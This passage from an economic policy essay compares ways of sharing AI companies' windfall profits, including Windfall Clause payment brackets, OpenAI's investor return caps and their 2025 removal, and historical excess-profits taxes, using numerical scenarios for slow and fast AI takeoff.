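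The growth rates in the table below are illustrations, not forecasts. The lowest GWP growth rate is close to the 3.1% that the IMF expects for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF's figure excludes inflation, so the profit growth rates do too. Each company starts with a profit of 0.1% of today's GWP and pays once a year.

| | Slow | Gradual | Fast |
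|---|---|---|---|
| Profit growth a year | 15% | 50% | 200% (profit triples) |
| GWP growth a year | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| Years from 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 21 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Annual payments before reaching 1% | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Last payment before reaching 1% | $19 billion | $13 billion | $10 billion |
| First payment after reaching 1% | $27 billion | $70 billion | $319 billion |

In the slow case, O'Keefe and colleagues are clearly right. The company pays for two decades, and its first payment as a windfall company is less than 50% larger than the one before. In the fast case, it pays $2.4 billion, then $9.8 billion, then $319 billion.

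A short practice period probably weakens the legal case less than it harms the distributor, the organisation that passes the money on. Even two payments are much better evidence than none that the company considered itself bound. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that the distributor would set up its procedures while little money was at stake, when people would be more likely to argue about them on their merits than out of self-interest. In the fast case, a distributor that had handled about $12 billion in total would have a year to prepare for $319 billion. Governments, charities and the company would know that the money was coming, and each would have a reason to fight over the rules. There would also be little time to find and repair a badly drafted definition before hundreds of billions of the company's dollars depended on it.

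NVIDIA's record suggests that the slow case is no longer a safe assumption. Its profit rose from 0.075% of GWP to about 0.21% in 21 months, and its latest quarterly net income was 105% higher than a year earlier. If its profit doubled every year and GWP grew by 6% a year, its profit would reach 1% of GWP in about two and a half years. Profits rarely double every year for that long, and NVIDIA's customers would have to fund the increase. But a company growing at that pace would cross the whole second bracket in 3.6 years, which is closer to the fast case than the gradual one.

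Profit can also jump suddenly, because it is the difference between two large numbers. Suppose an AI developer has revenue of $1 trillion and costs of $950 billion, so its profit is well inside the first bracket. The next year, revenue doubles and costs fall to $600 billion because it has finished training its new models. Its profit is now $1.4 trillion, which is more than 1% of GWP even if the world economy has grown by 6%. The developer has moved directly from the first bracket to the third without making any practice payments. This example is unusual for the company's size rather than its growth, since NVIDIA's revenue also roughly doubled in the past year.

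A company could practice paying from the day it signs, whatever its profit, by contributing a token sum of perhaps $1 million a year. This would give the distributor money to distribute and create a record of compliance, at almost no cost to the company.

Adding steps between the 1% and 20% rates would make the last jump less abrupt. For example, a company could owe 5% of profit between 0.3% and 0.6% of GWP, and 10% between 0.6% and 1%. In the fast case, the second payment would then be $42 billion instead of $10 billion, and the third would be about ten times larger than the second instead of 32 times. But a company would owe $73 billion on reaching 1% of today's GWP instead of about $12 billion, so fewer companies might sign.

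### Measuring profit against the world economy

O'Keefe and colleagues tie the brackets to GWP because a profit that looks extreme today might look modest in a much larger economy. Ordinary growth and inflation make a fixed sum easier to reach over time. The trillion-dollar ceiling that Bostrom suggested in 2014 equaled 1.15% of GWP in 2018 but equals only 0.78% now.

Tying the brackets to GWP works less well if AI causes the growth in GWP. A company that earns $2 trillion today would owe about $156 billion. If AI doubled GWP and the company still earned $2 trillion, it would drop to the second bracket and owe $17 billion. The lower bill is partly justified, since governments in a world twice as rich could collect far more through ordinary taxes. But the growth might come from replacing workers, and those workers would need support just when the company's bill fell by almost 90%.

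One remedy is to limit how far the thresholds can rise. In April 2026, the IMF projected GWP of $158 trillion in 2031. A contract signed now could base its thresholds on actual GWP or that projection, whichever is lower, with an adjustment for unexpected inflation. If AI then raised GWP to $200 trillion, the 20% rate would start at profits of $1.58 trillion instead of $2 trillion. The limit would hardly matter under slow takeoff, but under fast takeoff it would keep rising thresholds from reducing payments. The drawback is that, under fast takeoff, companies that had merely kept pace with the rest of the economy would also have to pay.

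The contract must also specify how to measure GWP. The IMF puts it at $126 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, and at $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By the second measure, a profit of $2 trillion would not count as a windfall, and NVIDIA would have owed nothing for the year to January 2026. Market rates suit this purpose better because companies pay in money, which converts at market rates. However, a stronger dollar then lowers the thresholds for companies that earn dollars.

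Smaller disagreements about GWP change a company's bill much less. Between April and October, the IMF raised its forecast of 2026 GWP by nearly $2 trillion. A revision of that size changes the bill for a company in the third bracket by less than $4 billion.

A more serious weakness is that the function applies to each company separately. If one company earns 9% of GWP, it owes 1.6% of GWP, or about $2.1 trillion. If ten companies earn 0.9% each, their combined profit is the same, but each stays in the second bracket, so together they owe $102 billion, a twentieth as much. The number of companies that gained makes no difference to workers who have lost their jobs. Under slow or gradual takeoff, profits are more likely to be spread across several companies than concentrated in one, because rivals have time to copy one another.

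The rate could instead depend on the combined profit of all the companies that have signed. Each of the ten would then pay about 18% of its profit. But a company could owe far more because its rivals did well, which would make signing much riskier. Competitors would also have to agree on shared financial terms. A reader commenting on *FHI Report*, a post introducing the Windfall Clause on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a related proposal that companies use the Clause to insure each other's shareholders against losing the AI race. O'Keefe thought this might run into antitrust problems.

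Lowering the thresholds is a simpler answer. If the 20% rate started at 0.5% of GWP instead of 1%, each of the ten companies would owe about $107 billion instead of $10 billion. A designer who expects slow or gradual takeoff should therefore focus more on where the 20% rate starts than on the top rate.

### When a company reinvests everything

A company can also owe little because it spends its earnings on growth. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a badly designed function might lead companies to make unnecessary capital expenditures to keep profits low. Researchers' salaries and rented computing power reduce profit in the year the company pays for them, while the cost of buying a data centre reduces profit gradually, as depreciation, over the years the company expects to use it.

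Suppose a developer earns $600 billion before depreciation and spends all of it on data centres and chips that will last five years. In the first year it deducts $120 billion, so its profit is $480 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, is zero. It owes $3.5 billion under the example function and has to borrow to pay. If it earns and spends the same amounts every year, depreciation reaches $600 billion in the fifth year and profit falls to zero. If it had rented the computing power instead, it would have shown no profit from the start.

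Capital spending in 2026 is large enough for the timing of depreciation to matter. NVIDIA's revenue over the past four quarters was $362 billion, and data centres accounted for 93% of revenue in the latest quarter. NVIDIA records its profit on these sales immediately, but buyers that own the chips spread the cost over several years. The industry's total profits therefore look higher during a building boom than they will later, when buyers record more of the depreciation.

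NVIDIA could easily pay. It owned only $10.4 billion of property and equipment in January 2026 and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter. A developer that builds its own data centres could report a similar profit but have no cash.

Reinvestment often delays the payment instead of avoiding it. If the data centres are a good investment, they will produce larger profits later, and the company will pay a share of those. Under slow takeoff, a distributor can wait. Under fast takeoff, a three-year delay could outlast the period when people most need help, and the company would meanwhile use the money to extend its lead.

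O'Keefe and colleagues called a function based on market value "especially promising". A company can hide profits by spending more, but it can't easily push down its share price without angering its shareholders. Market value also reflects the profits investors expect in future, so it could rise well before profits do. NVIDIA was worth $4.76 trillion in February 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has another earnings blowout for Q4 with revenues of $68.1B*. That was about 34 times its pre-tax profit for the year just ended. A function based on market value would need different thresholds from one based on profit, because NVIDIA's market value was already 4% of GWP.

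Prices also move much faster than profits. In the hours after NVIDIA announced those results, its shares rose by 2.7%, adding about $129 billion to its value. That is as much as a company has to earn in a year to reach the second bracket. Averaging the price over a year or more would smooth out some of this, but investors can be wrong for longer than that, and a company might pay on gains that later vanish. Developers that haven't listed their shares have no daily price to average. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that a company could owe money while making no profit, a difficulty that payment in shares would ease.

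Profit is still the better basis for large payments, since it is easier to verify and usually means the company has money to pay. Market value is more useful as an early signal. A contract could start the practice payments when a company's average market value passes a certain share of GWP, even if the company reports a loss.

### How high should the rate be?

Some critics find the example far too lenient, including one reader of an introduction to the Windfall Clause by Strad (2025), who called the function "way too mild" and thought a top rate of 50% much too low. The payments are modest next to the profits. A company that earned 2% of GWP would pay $268 billion, or about $33 for each person in the world, and keep $2.3 trillion before tax. That payment seems inadequate if AI has put a large share of those people out of work.

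But raising the top rate would do little about it, because that rate applies only to profits above $12.8 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine a company earning so much, because even with a generous profit margin of 20%, it would need at least half of all the revenue in the world. That is too reassuring, because NVIDIA's margin is 67%, and at that margin revenue equal to 15% of GWP would be enough. Even so, that is about 53 times NVIDIA's revenue over the past four quarters, and a company could earn many times the largest profit in history without paying the 50% rate. Raising the 20% rate to 50% would have much more effect, because the company at 2% of GWP would then owe a quarter of its profit instead of a tenth.

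Taxes limit how high any rate can go. If a company pays 25% corporate tax and can't deduct its donations, a marginal rate above 75% would make it lose money on every extra dollar it earned. This constraint applies in the United States, where, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, a company can deduct donations only up to 10% of its taxable income. Under the example function, payments pass that limit when profit reaches about 1.9% of GWP.

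Others think even the existing rates would do harm. In the discussion below *FHI Report*, a former equity analyst who writes as Larks gives the example of a fairly risky project with a 20% return before tax. Corporate tax takes a quarter of the return and the Windfall Clause takes half, which leaves 5%. Investors would almost certainly want more, so the company would not go ahead with the project and society would lose its benefits.

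The example uses the 50% rate, which hardly any company would face. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%. O'Keefe and colleagues use 10% as the approximate return that investors in internet software firms require. If that is the minimum, a project must earn 13.3% before tax to go ahead without a Windfall Clause, 18.2% in the 20% bracket and 40% in the 50% bracket. The 20% bracket would therefore prevent projects that would have earned between 13.3% and 18.2%. This loss is real, but much smaller than Larks suggests.

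Some of those projects would still go ahead, because a rival that hadn't signed could take on any that earned more than 13.3%. Some investment would therefore move from companies that share their profits to companies that don't. This is less harmful to society than losing the projects altogether, but it could give a company in a close race a good reason not to sign.

Larks's deeper argument, about long-run growth, draws on the Chamley–Judd result in economics that the best long-run tax rate on income from capital is zero under certain assumptions. Taxing investment returns every year discourages people from building up capital, so workers eventually have less equipment and earn lower wages. On this view, governments that want to redistribute should tax people's consumption or income instead of companies' profits.

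*The Windfall Clause* offers several replies to the concern that sharing profits would discourage innovation. Windfalls are unlikely enough to make up very little of a company's expected value, so sharing them should barely affect its decisions. A company would still keep half of any further profit in the top bracket. And if a windfall does occur, the gains from innovation will already be so large that sharing them matters more than adding to them.

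The first reply holds at the time of signing but weakens as a windfall becomes likely. Larks points out that a company might sign while the expected cost is low and later find its incentives sharply reduced. A company planning a data centre two years before it expects to pass the 1% threshold would factor in almost the full 20% rate. This is a bigger problem under fast takeoff, because more of the investment happens when a windfall already looks likely. Larks also rejects the third reply, arguing that great wealth doesn't make further growth less valuable.

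*The Windfall Clause* also suggests that sharing profits would make companies bear some of the costs that AI imposes on others. Larks objects that profit is not itself a harm, so taxing it is a poor way to discourage harm. O'Keefe compares such a tax to funding roads with a petrol tax, which only roughly matches the wear each driver causes, and agrees that a charge on the harm itself would be better.

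In the same discussion, O'Keefe accepted that the Windfall Clause would discourage innovation to some extent and that the 2020 report had not adequately answered the case against taxing corporate income. He still thought the Clause's benefits probably outweighed this drawback. He cited work by Korinek in favour of taxing capital, but admitted that it might not support the Clause, which does not necessarily target rents. Rents are profits beyond what investors needed to make a project worthwhile, so taking part of them doesn't stop the project.

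Much of the dispute depends on whether a windfall would consist of rents. The example function doesn't separate rents from ordinary returns, because it is based on the size of a profit and not the return on the money invested. A company with $26 trillion of capital and a 5% return would earn $1.3 trillion and pay the 20% rate on the last part of it, even though its investors earned only an average return. A company that made $100 billion on a $50 billion investment would pay nothing.

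NVIDIA looks much more like the second company. In the year to January 2026, it earned $141 billion before tax, while its shareholders' equity, the value of its assets minus its debts, rose from $79 billion to $157 billion. That is a return of over 100% on average equity, far more than investors needed to keep the company going, though part of it is a reward for risks they took years ago. A rate well above 20% would stop few worthwhile projects if the first AI windfall resembles NVIDIA's profits, but it could stop many if the windfall comes from a developer that has spent trillions of dollars on data centres.

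A function could allow for both by exempting a normal return. If a company deducted 10% of its invested capital from its profit before applying the rates, a project that earned only the return its investors required would not increase what the company owed. The designer could then raise the 20% rate to 40% or more with much less harm to investment. But the function would lose some of the transparency that O'Keefe and colleagues put first on their list, because the company and the distributor would have to agree on how much capital the company had invested, including years of research spending that its balance sheet mostly leaves out.

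## Capping what investors can earn

Exempting a normal return ties what a company owes to what its investors put in. A cap on returns does the same more crudely, because the marginal rate jumps from 0% to 100% once an investor has earned the agreed multiple of their investment. The cap applies to each investor's total return rather than to the company's yearly profit, as the windfall function does, so two shareholders in the same company can reach their limits years apart.

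Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion under a 100-fold cap, and the investment pays out a total of $110 billion. The cap sends $10 billion to the public purpose, whereas a flat 20% share would send $22 billion. If the investment pays out $700 billion, the cap sends $600 billion and the share only $140 billion. The company pays out the same total either way, so a cap doesn't reduce its budget for research or data centres. However, it may make investors less willing to fund the company.

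### OpenAI's caps, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would negotiate a cap on returns with each investor in advance. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the company expected to agree lower multiples in later rounds as the risks fell. Employees' returns were also capped. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI also warned that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

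Lower multiples for later investors matter because later investments are larger. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* says that Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, with a 100-fold cap. The cap figure is doubtful, since Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Under a 100-fold cap, $13 billion could have earned $1.3 trillion before any of the return on it went to the nonprofit, compared with $91 billion under a sevenfold cap. According to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors.

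In November 2023, The Economist's *Non-profit motives* reported a rule change that would raise OpenAI's cap by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the change. The article also reported that the company could reinvest all its profits until it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Investors might therefore wait a long time for any payout, which partly justifies the yearly rise.

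By 2024 investors wanted the caps removed. One told the Financial Times that there was a lot of talk of a more traditional investment "so we're not capped on our upside", as Wccftech reported in *OpenAI Considering Removing Cap On Profits For Investors*. Later that year OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company moved to a structure without caps. Half of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese group SoftBank also depended on the restructuring, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*.

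Altman announced the end of the caps in May 2025. He argued that they had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests, and all its investors received ordinary stock. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop this but agreed not to object. Delaware's review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

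### How growth changes what a cap collects

The table below follows the same $1 billion investment under a fixed 100-fold cap and under one that rises by 20% a year from the day of the investment. It uses the growth rates from the earlier illustration of how quickly profits could cross the windfall brackets. For simplicity, it assumes the investor takes the whole payout at once. In the fast case, growth stops after six years, because no company can keep tripling in value for long.

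If the investment grows at a yearly rate g and the cap grows at a yearly rate c, the cap binds after log(100) / log((1 + g)/(1 + c)) years. If g is no higher than c, the cap never binds.

| | Slow | Gradual | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the investment's value | 15% a year | 50% a year | 200% a year for six years |
| Fixed cap binds after | 33 years | 11.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Rising cap binds after | Never | 20.6 years | 5 years |
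| **Payout after 6 years** | $2.3 billion | $11 billion | $729 billion |
| To the public purpose, fixed cap | Nothing | Nothing | $629 billion |
| To the public purpose, rising cap | Nothing | Nothing | $430 billion |
| **Payout after 15 years** | $8.1 billion | $438 billion | $729 billion |
| To the public purpose, fixed cap | Nothing | $338 billion | $629 billion |
| To the public purpose, rising cap | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

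In the fast case, the rising cap yields $430 billion if the payout comes after six years but nothing if it comes after fifteen. By then the investment has stopped growing and the cap has risen to $1.5 trillion. An investor who could postpone the payout for eleven years would keep all of it. OpenAI's rule that only directors without a stake could vote on payouts offered some protection against deliberate delay, but a company that reinvests everything for a decade causes the same delay without anyone intending it.

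A fixed multiple has the opposite fault. A return of 100 times the investment works out to 15% a year over 33 years, but 200% a year over 4.2 years. The cap is therefore strictest for patient investors under slow takeoff and most generous under fast takeoff, when the money is probably most needed for the public purpose.

A better design would use the starting multiple to compensate investors for risk and the yearly rise to compensate them for waiting. For example, a tenfold cap that rose by 10% a year would reach about 18-fold after six years and 42-fold after fifteen. It would pass on $711 billion in the fast case after six years and $396 billion in the gradual case after fifteen. In the slow case, it would not limit returns for half a century. A tenfold starting cap would suit an investment with perhaps a one-in-five chance of success, but not a long shot like OpenAI in 2019. The reported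 plan combined a generous yearly rise with a starting multiple that already compensated investors generously for risk.

### The Foundation's stake and warrant

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and its value rises and falls in proportion to everyone else's shares. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

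OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares are involved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the deal including a former OpenAI employee, describes the condition as a tenfold rise "over the next 15 years", which might allow an earlier payment, but OpenAI's description refers to the price at expiration. The Foundation's tax filing valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, probably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report.

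A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. If OpenAI's shares grew by 15% a year, as in the slow case above, they would be worth 8.1 times as much in 2040 and the warrant would pay nothing. If they grew by 50% a year, the price would pass the tenfold mark in under six years, and the Foundation would wait another nine years for its shares. If the price tripled every year, it would pass the mark in about two years, and the Foundation would wait nearly thirteen more.

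Under fast takeoff, the waiting period mostly delays the money and does little to test whether the company's success lasts. People who lost their jobs in 2029 would get no help from the warrant until 2040, unless the Foundation could borrow against it. The price might also fall back below the mark before then. The tenfold condition would become easier to meet, because an economy with 15% real growth and 2% inflation would be about eleven times as large in dollars after 15 years, and a company that only kept pace with it would qualify. A designer could avoid both problems by releasing some shares each time the price stayed above a milestone for a year, and by setting the milestones relative to the size of the economy.

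Whether the public lost by the exchange depends on how much investors could have earned under the old caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine of about $272 billion in total. If that is right and the caps stayed fixed, a 26% stake is worth more to the Foundation as long as OpenAI pays out less than about $368 billion over its life. Above that, the old arrangement was better for the Foundation, by a growing margin. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would receive about $4.7 trillion under the caps but $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. The newsletter Obsolete quotes a report by The Information that the warrant might add hundreds of billions at a valuation of $5 trillion.

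If the reported 20% rise applied to every investor, caps worth $272 billion in 2025 would have grown to about $4.2 trillion by 2040. The 26% stake would then be the better deal for any payout below about $5.7 trillion, even without the warrant. Much of the public's loss may therefore have come from the rule change reported in 2023, which attracted far less attention than the restructuring. The loss from the restructuring itself is largest under fast takeoff, when OpenAI could have paid out trillions before the caps rose much. Under slow takeoff, the Foundation is probably better off with ordinary shares, since payouts might never have exceeded the caps. These figures leave out the roughly 2% stake that the nonprofit reportedly held before, and any dilution of the 26% when OpenAI issues new shares.

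### A temporary public cap

The European Union tried another kind of cap during the 2022 energy crisis. Expensive gas had raised the market price of all electricity, including power from wind, solar and nuclear plants whose costs had hardly changed. In October 2022 EU governments agreed to cap those producers' revenue at €180 per megawatt-hour from December 1, 2022 to June 30, 2023. Governments collected the excess and used it to help electricity customers.

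The European Commission estimated that the cap could raise up to €117 billion a year. It raised far less, mainly because prices fell. German wholesale prices averaged more than €460 per megawatt-hour in August 2022 and about €250 in December, but stayed below €180 every month from January to June 2023. A German plant selling at those average prices would have earned more than the EU limit in only one of the cap's seven months. Some countries set lower limits, as the rules allowed.

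The EU legislated quickly. The Commission proposed the cap in mid-September, and governments adopted it three weeks later under an emergency power that did not require a vote in the European Parliament. The cap still began three months after the peak. A government that wants to cap AI profits during a two-year surge would need to pass the law beforehand and leave only the starting date open.

Electricity was also unusually simple for the EU to measure. A megawatt-hour is the same from one year to the next, and meters already recorded how many each plant sold. AI has no comparable unit. The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling about 13-fold a year, so a limit on revenue per query would be far too generous within months. A government could instead limit revenue per chip during a shortage, but it would need to set a new limit for each generation of chips.

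A cap's effect on supply also matters. The wind farms and nuclear plants already existed, and a cap of €180 left most of them very profitable, so their owners had no reason to switch them off. The high price of AI chips, by contrast, is one reason companies build more chip factories. A cap that investors expected to last would slow that construction and prolong the shortage. A short cap with a credible end date does less harm, but it suits a brief price surge better than a lead that one developer might hold for years.

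### Investors, renegotiation and incentives

OpenAI's largest investors disliked the caps. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, the nonprofit came to believe that it could not raise enough capped investment to reach AGI. The Information reported that removing the caps also made it possible again to sell shares to the public. But Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment did not really constrain fundraising.

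Zingales is probably right about a 100-fold cap, but late investors had lower ones. Someone who invested at a valuation of $500 billion with a sevenfold cap would reach the limit when the company was worth $3.5 trillion. NVIDIA was worth more than that in February 2026, so such an investor has good reason to think the cap might limit their returns. Raising the cap to 100-fold would remove that concern but make the cap meaningless, because the company would have to be worth $50 trillion, or almost 40% of a year's gross world product, for the investor to reach it. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who sued over its transformation, testified that capped investments were compatible with a charitable mission unless the limits were so high that they allowed unlimited gains, The Mendocino Voice reported.

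OpenAI might still have raised the money with caps in place by selling shares at a lower price, at the expense of existing shareholders. But a company is in a weak position to insist on caps when its rivals offer unlimited returns, which is the best part of Altman's argument. A cap set by law for every developer would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country. As Obsolete points out, investors have little reason to fight a cap unless they see a real chance of reaching it. A cap, like a Windfall Clause, is therefore easiest to adopt while a windfall looks remote. Under fast takeoff, investors could turn against it within a year or two.

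OpenAI's history also shows how easily the people bound by a cap can change it. No one had to break a contract, because the nonprofit stood to receive the excess and its board voted unanimously for the exchange. After the restructuring, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the for-profit company. Remedies for broken promises are of little use when the party entitled to the money agrees to give it up. Musk's lawsuit did not reverse the change. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, after the company's lawyers argued that he had sued too late, and he said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

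OpenAI's nonprofit did receive something for giving up its claim. The plan reported in January 2025 would have given it about $30 billion, or 9–19% of the company, and it ended up with 26%. Not For Private Gain credits the attorneys general with many of the other improvements to the deal. Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit should have received 20–40% for its control of the company alone, not counting the profits above the caps. A cap would be harder to bargain away if the profits above it belonged to an organisation that shared no directors with the company, and if any change also needed the consent of a court or regulator that had to publish its own estimate of what the public was giving up.

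Even a cap that nobody can change creates awkward incentives once investors reach it, because they no longer gain from higher profits but may still have votes, contracts and influence. Suppose a cloud company has reached the cap on its shares in an AI developer and also rents computing power to it. If it charges the developer $10 billion more a year, it keeps all of that money, and the public's share falls by the same amount. Employees who have reached their caps also have less reason to stay, perhaps just when the developer's work is most dangerous.

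OpenAI's founders partly intended the cap to weaken financial incentives. The 2019 structure put the mission ahead of investors' returns, and OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another project to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. An investor whose returns have reached the cap loses nothing if the company delays a risky product. Under the new arrangement, the Foundation has the opposite incentive, because its warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed.

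Letting investors keep a small part of the excess would make them less indifferent to profits above the cap. The EU's rules let governments leave electricity producers 10% of their revenue above the cap, so that producers still gained from selling more. With the same allowance, the investor in the fast case would keep $163 billion of the $729 billion instead of $100 billion, and the public purpose would receive $566 billion. But the cloud company would still profit by overcharging the developer, so the developer would need independent directors to approve its contracts with large shareholders.

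## Choosing between taxes on profits, AI use and consumption

A Windfall Clause binds only the companies that sign it, and OpenAI dropped its caps once investors objected. A government can make every company pay, but it has to choose whether to tax unusually high profits, the use of AI, people's spending or the ownership of capital. The right choice depends on where AI's gains end up. For example, a tax on developers' profits collects nothing from a bank that has cut its costs with cheap AI, and a tax on spending collects little from an owner who reinvests everything.

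### Defining normal profit

An excess-profits tax applies to whatever a company earns above a normal profit. According to *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022), governments have defined normal profit as either the company's average profit over a few earlier years or a fixed percentage of its capital. In the First World War, Britain let each company exempt its average profit in any two of the three years before the war or 6–8% of its capital, whichever was larger. The US law of 1918 required companies to calculate their tax by both methods and pay the larger amount, but in the Second World War US companies could pay the smaller.

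Excess profit can be defined as profit above a company's past earnings or above a percentage of its capital. The first definition suits a tax on gains from a particular event, such as a war. The second also catches companies that were unusually profitable all along. Both work badly for a young company.

Suppose an AI developer loses $20 billion a year for three years, mostly on research and rented computing power, and then makes $100 billion in the fourth. The EU's 2022 levy on fossil-fuel companies, the solidarity contribution, treated a negative average past profit as zero. Under that rule, the whole $100 billion would be excess profit. At Britain's 1918 rate of 80%, the developer would owe $80 billion, although its net profit over the four years is only $40 billion.

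The tax is barely lower under the capital method. If the law counts the full $60 billion that investors put in, an 8% return exempts $4.8 billion and the tax is still $76 billion. The exemption is smaller if the law counts only assets on the balance sheet, which mostly leaves out research. An 8% return also doesn't compensate investors for risk. An investor who puts equal amounts into five such developers and sees four fail needs a fivefold return on the last one to break even. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, warn that high profits may be a reward for risk rather than true rents.

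The capital method becomes generous once the developer starts to build data centres. With $1 trillion of them, it can earn $80 billion a year before paying anything. At an 80% tax rate, each further $1 billion of capital also lowers its tax bill by $64 million a year, so it has a reason to build data centres it doesn't need.

Taxes on oil and mining offer a better model. Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax, which dates from 1987, takes 40% of a project's net cash flow, but only after the company has recovered its earlier losses with interest. The interest rate is the long-term bond rate plus five percentage points. At 10%, the developer's losses would have grown to about $73 billion by the fourth year. Deducting them would leave $27 billion to be taxed at 40%, for a bill of about $11 billion. But because companies deduct new investment immediately, a developer that reinvests everything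 owes nothing, possibly until a fast takeoff is over.

### How long past windfall taxes took

The table below shows how quickly governments have taxed sudden profits. For the two energy levies of 2022, the count starts at Russia's invasion of Ukraine. European gas prices had already risen steeply the previous autumn, so starting then would add about five months.

| Tax | Shock | Law | Delay | First money | Rate | Yield |
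|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK excess profits duty | August 1914 | December 1915 | 16 months | 1916 | 80% in 1918 | 4.5% of GDP in 1918 |
| US excess-profits tax | September 1939 | October 1940 | 13 months | 1941 | 30–95% | 2.2% of GDP in 1943 |
| US crude oil windfall profit tax | April 1979 | April 1980 | 12 months | Spring 1980 | Up to 70% | $80 billion in total |
| UK Energy Profits Levy | February 2022 | July 2022 | 5 months | Within a year | 25% at first | About £5 billion in the first year |
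| EU solidarity contribution | February 2022 | October 2022 | 7 months | Mostly 2023 | At least 33% | €25 billion expected |

The wartime taxes raised the most relative to the economy. Britain's tax supplied 32% of government revenue in 1918, and the US tax supplied about 22% in 1943. British companies earned an average return on equity of 26% before tax in 1915–1918, compared with 10% before the war. After tax they still earned 15%, so even a very high rate left them better off than before the war. But Hebous and colleagues point out that companies moving profits abroad is a much bigger problem now than then.

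The US oil tax is the best example of a tax on a windfall that did not last. The federal government had controlled domestic oil prices since 1971. When President Carter announced in April 1979 that he would lift the controls, oil from older wells was selling for about $6 a barrel, against a market price of about $24. The owners of those wells stood to gain the difference without drilling any new ones.

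The windfall profit tax on oil took a share of the difference between the market price and a base price that rose with inflation, so it depended little on a company's profits. In 1980, when oil averaged $32.37 a barrel and the base price for older oil was $12.81, a large company owed about $13.70 a barrel. By the spring of 1988 the base price had risen to $19.54, but oil averaged only $13.25 that year, so the company owed nothing.

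Congress expected the crude oil windfall profit tax of the 1980s to raise $393 billion over eleven years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, it raised $80 billion, or only about $38 billion after allowing for lower income tax payments and other offsets. In 1987 the forecast was $52.5 billion and the yield was $15 million. The tax also reduced domestic oil production by between 1% and 8%, and Congress repealed it in August 1988. AI prices are falling much faster than oil prices did, so a government that promised people a permanent income based on an early AI revenue forecast could face a similar shortfall.

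The UK levy came closer to its forecast. The government expected £5 billion in the first year, and the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Funding fair growth* reports that the levy raised that much, but the household support package it helped fund cost about £37 billion. The levy was due to end in 2025, but later governments raised the rate and moved the end date to 2028 and then to 2030. These extensions give AI investors reason to doubt any promise that a windfall tax will be brief.

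The EU's solidarity contribution applied to oil, gas, coal and refining companies. It took at least a third of the part of a company's 2022 or 2023 profit that was more than 20% above its 2018–2021 average. Because the law applied from the start of 2022, the seven-month delay in adopting it cost governments little revenue. Britain also backdated its 1915 tax on profits to the start of the war. Backdating recovers the money, but it doesn't help people who needed support in the meantime, and an AI developer may already have spent its profits on chips.

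A delay of about a year hardly matters under slow takeoff. Under gradual takeoff, it takes up a tenth to a fifth of the period in which profits shift. If the largest profits change hands within two years, a 16-month delay takes up two-thirds of that time.

The revenue lost by taxing late depends on how profits move over time. Almost half of the oil tax's revenue arose in 1980 and 1981, according to calendar-year data in FRED's *Taxes on production and imports*, so Congress would have missed that revenue if it had acted two years later. If a company's profits triple every year, from $10 billion to $30 billion to $90 billion, a tax that misses the first year loses only 8% of its base over the three years. Acting quickly therefore matters most when profits spike briefly, such as chip makers' profits during a shortage.

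An AI tax may also take longer to introduce than the delays in the table suggest. The oil tax took a year to pass, but presidents had proposed similar taxes in 1974 and 1977, and Congress borrowed its categories of oil from existing price controls. The tax was also simple to withhold, since refiners subtracted it from what they paid producers and deposited it twice a month. Chung's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1985* records the first full quarter of tax as early as June 1980. An AI tax has no comparable base to build on. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a curiosity to a technology that transforms the economy.

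### Taxing computing power and tokens

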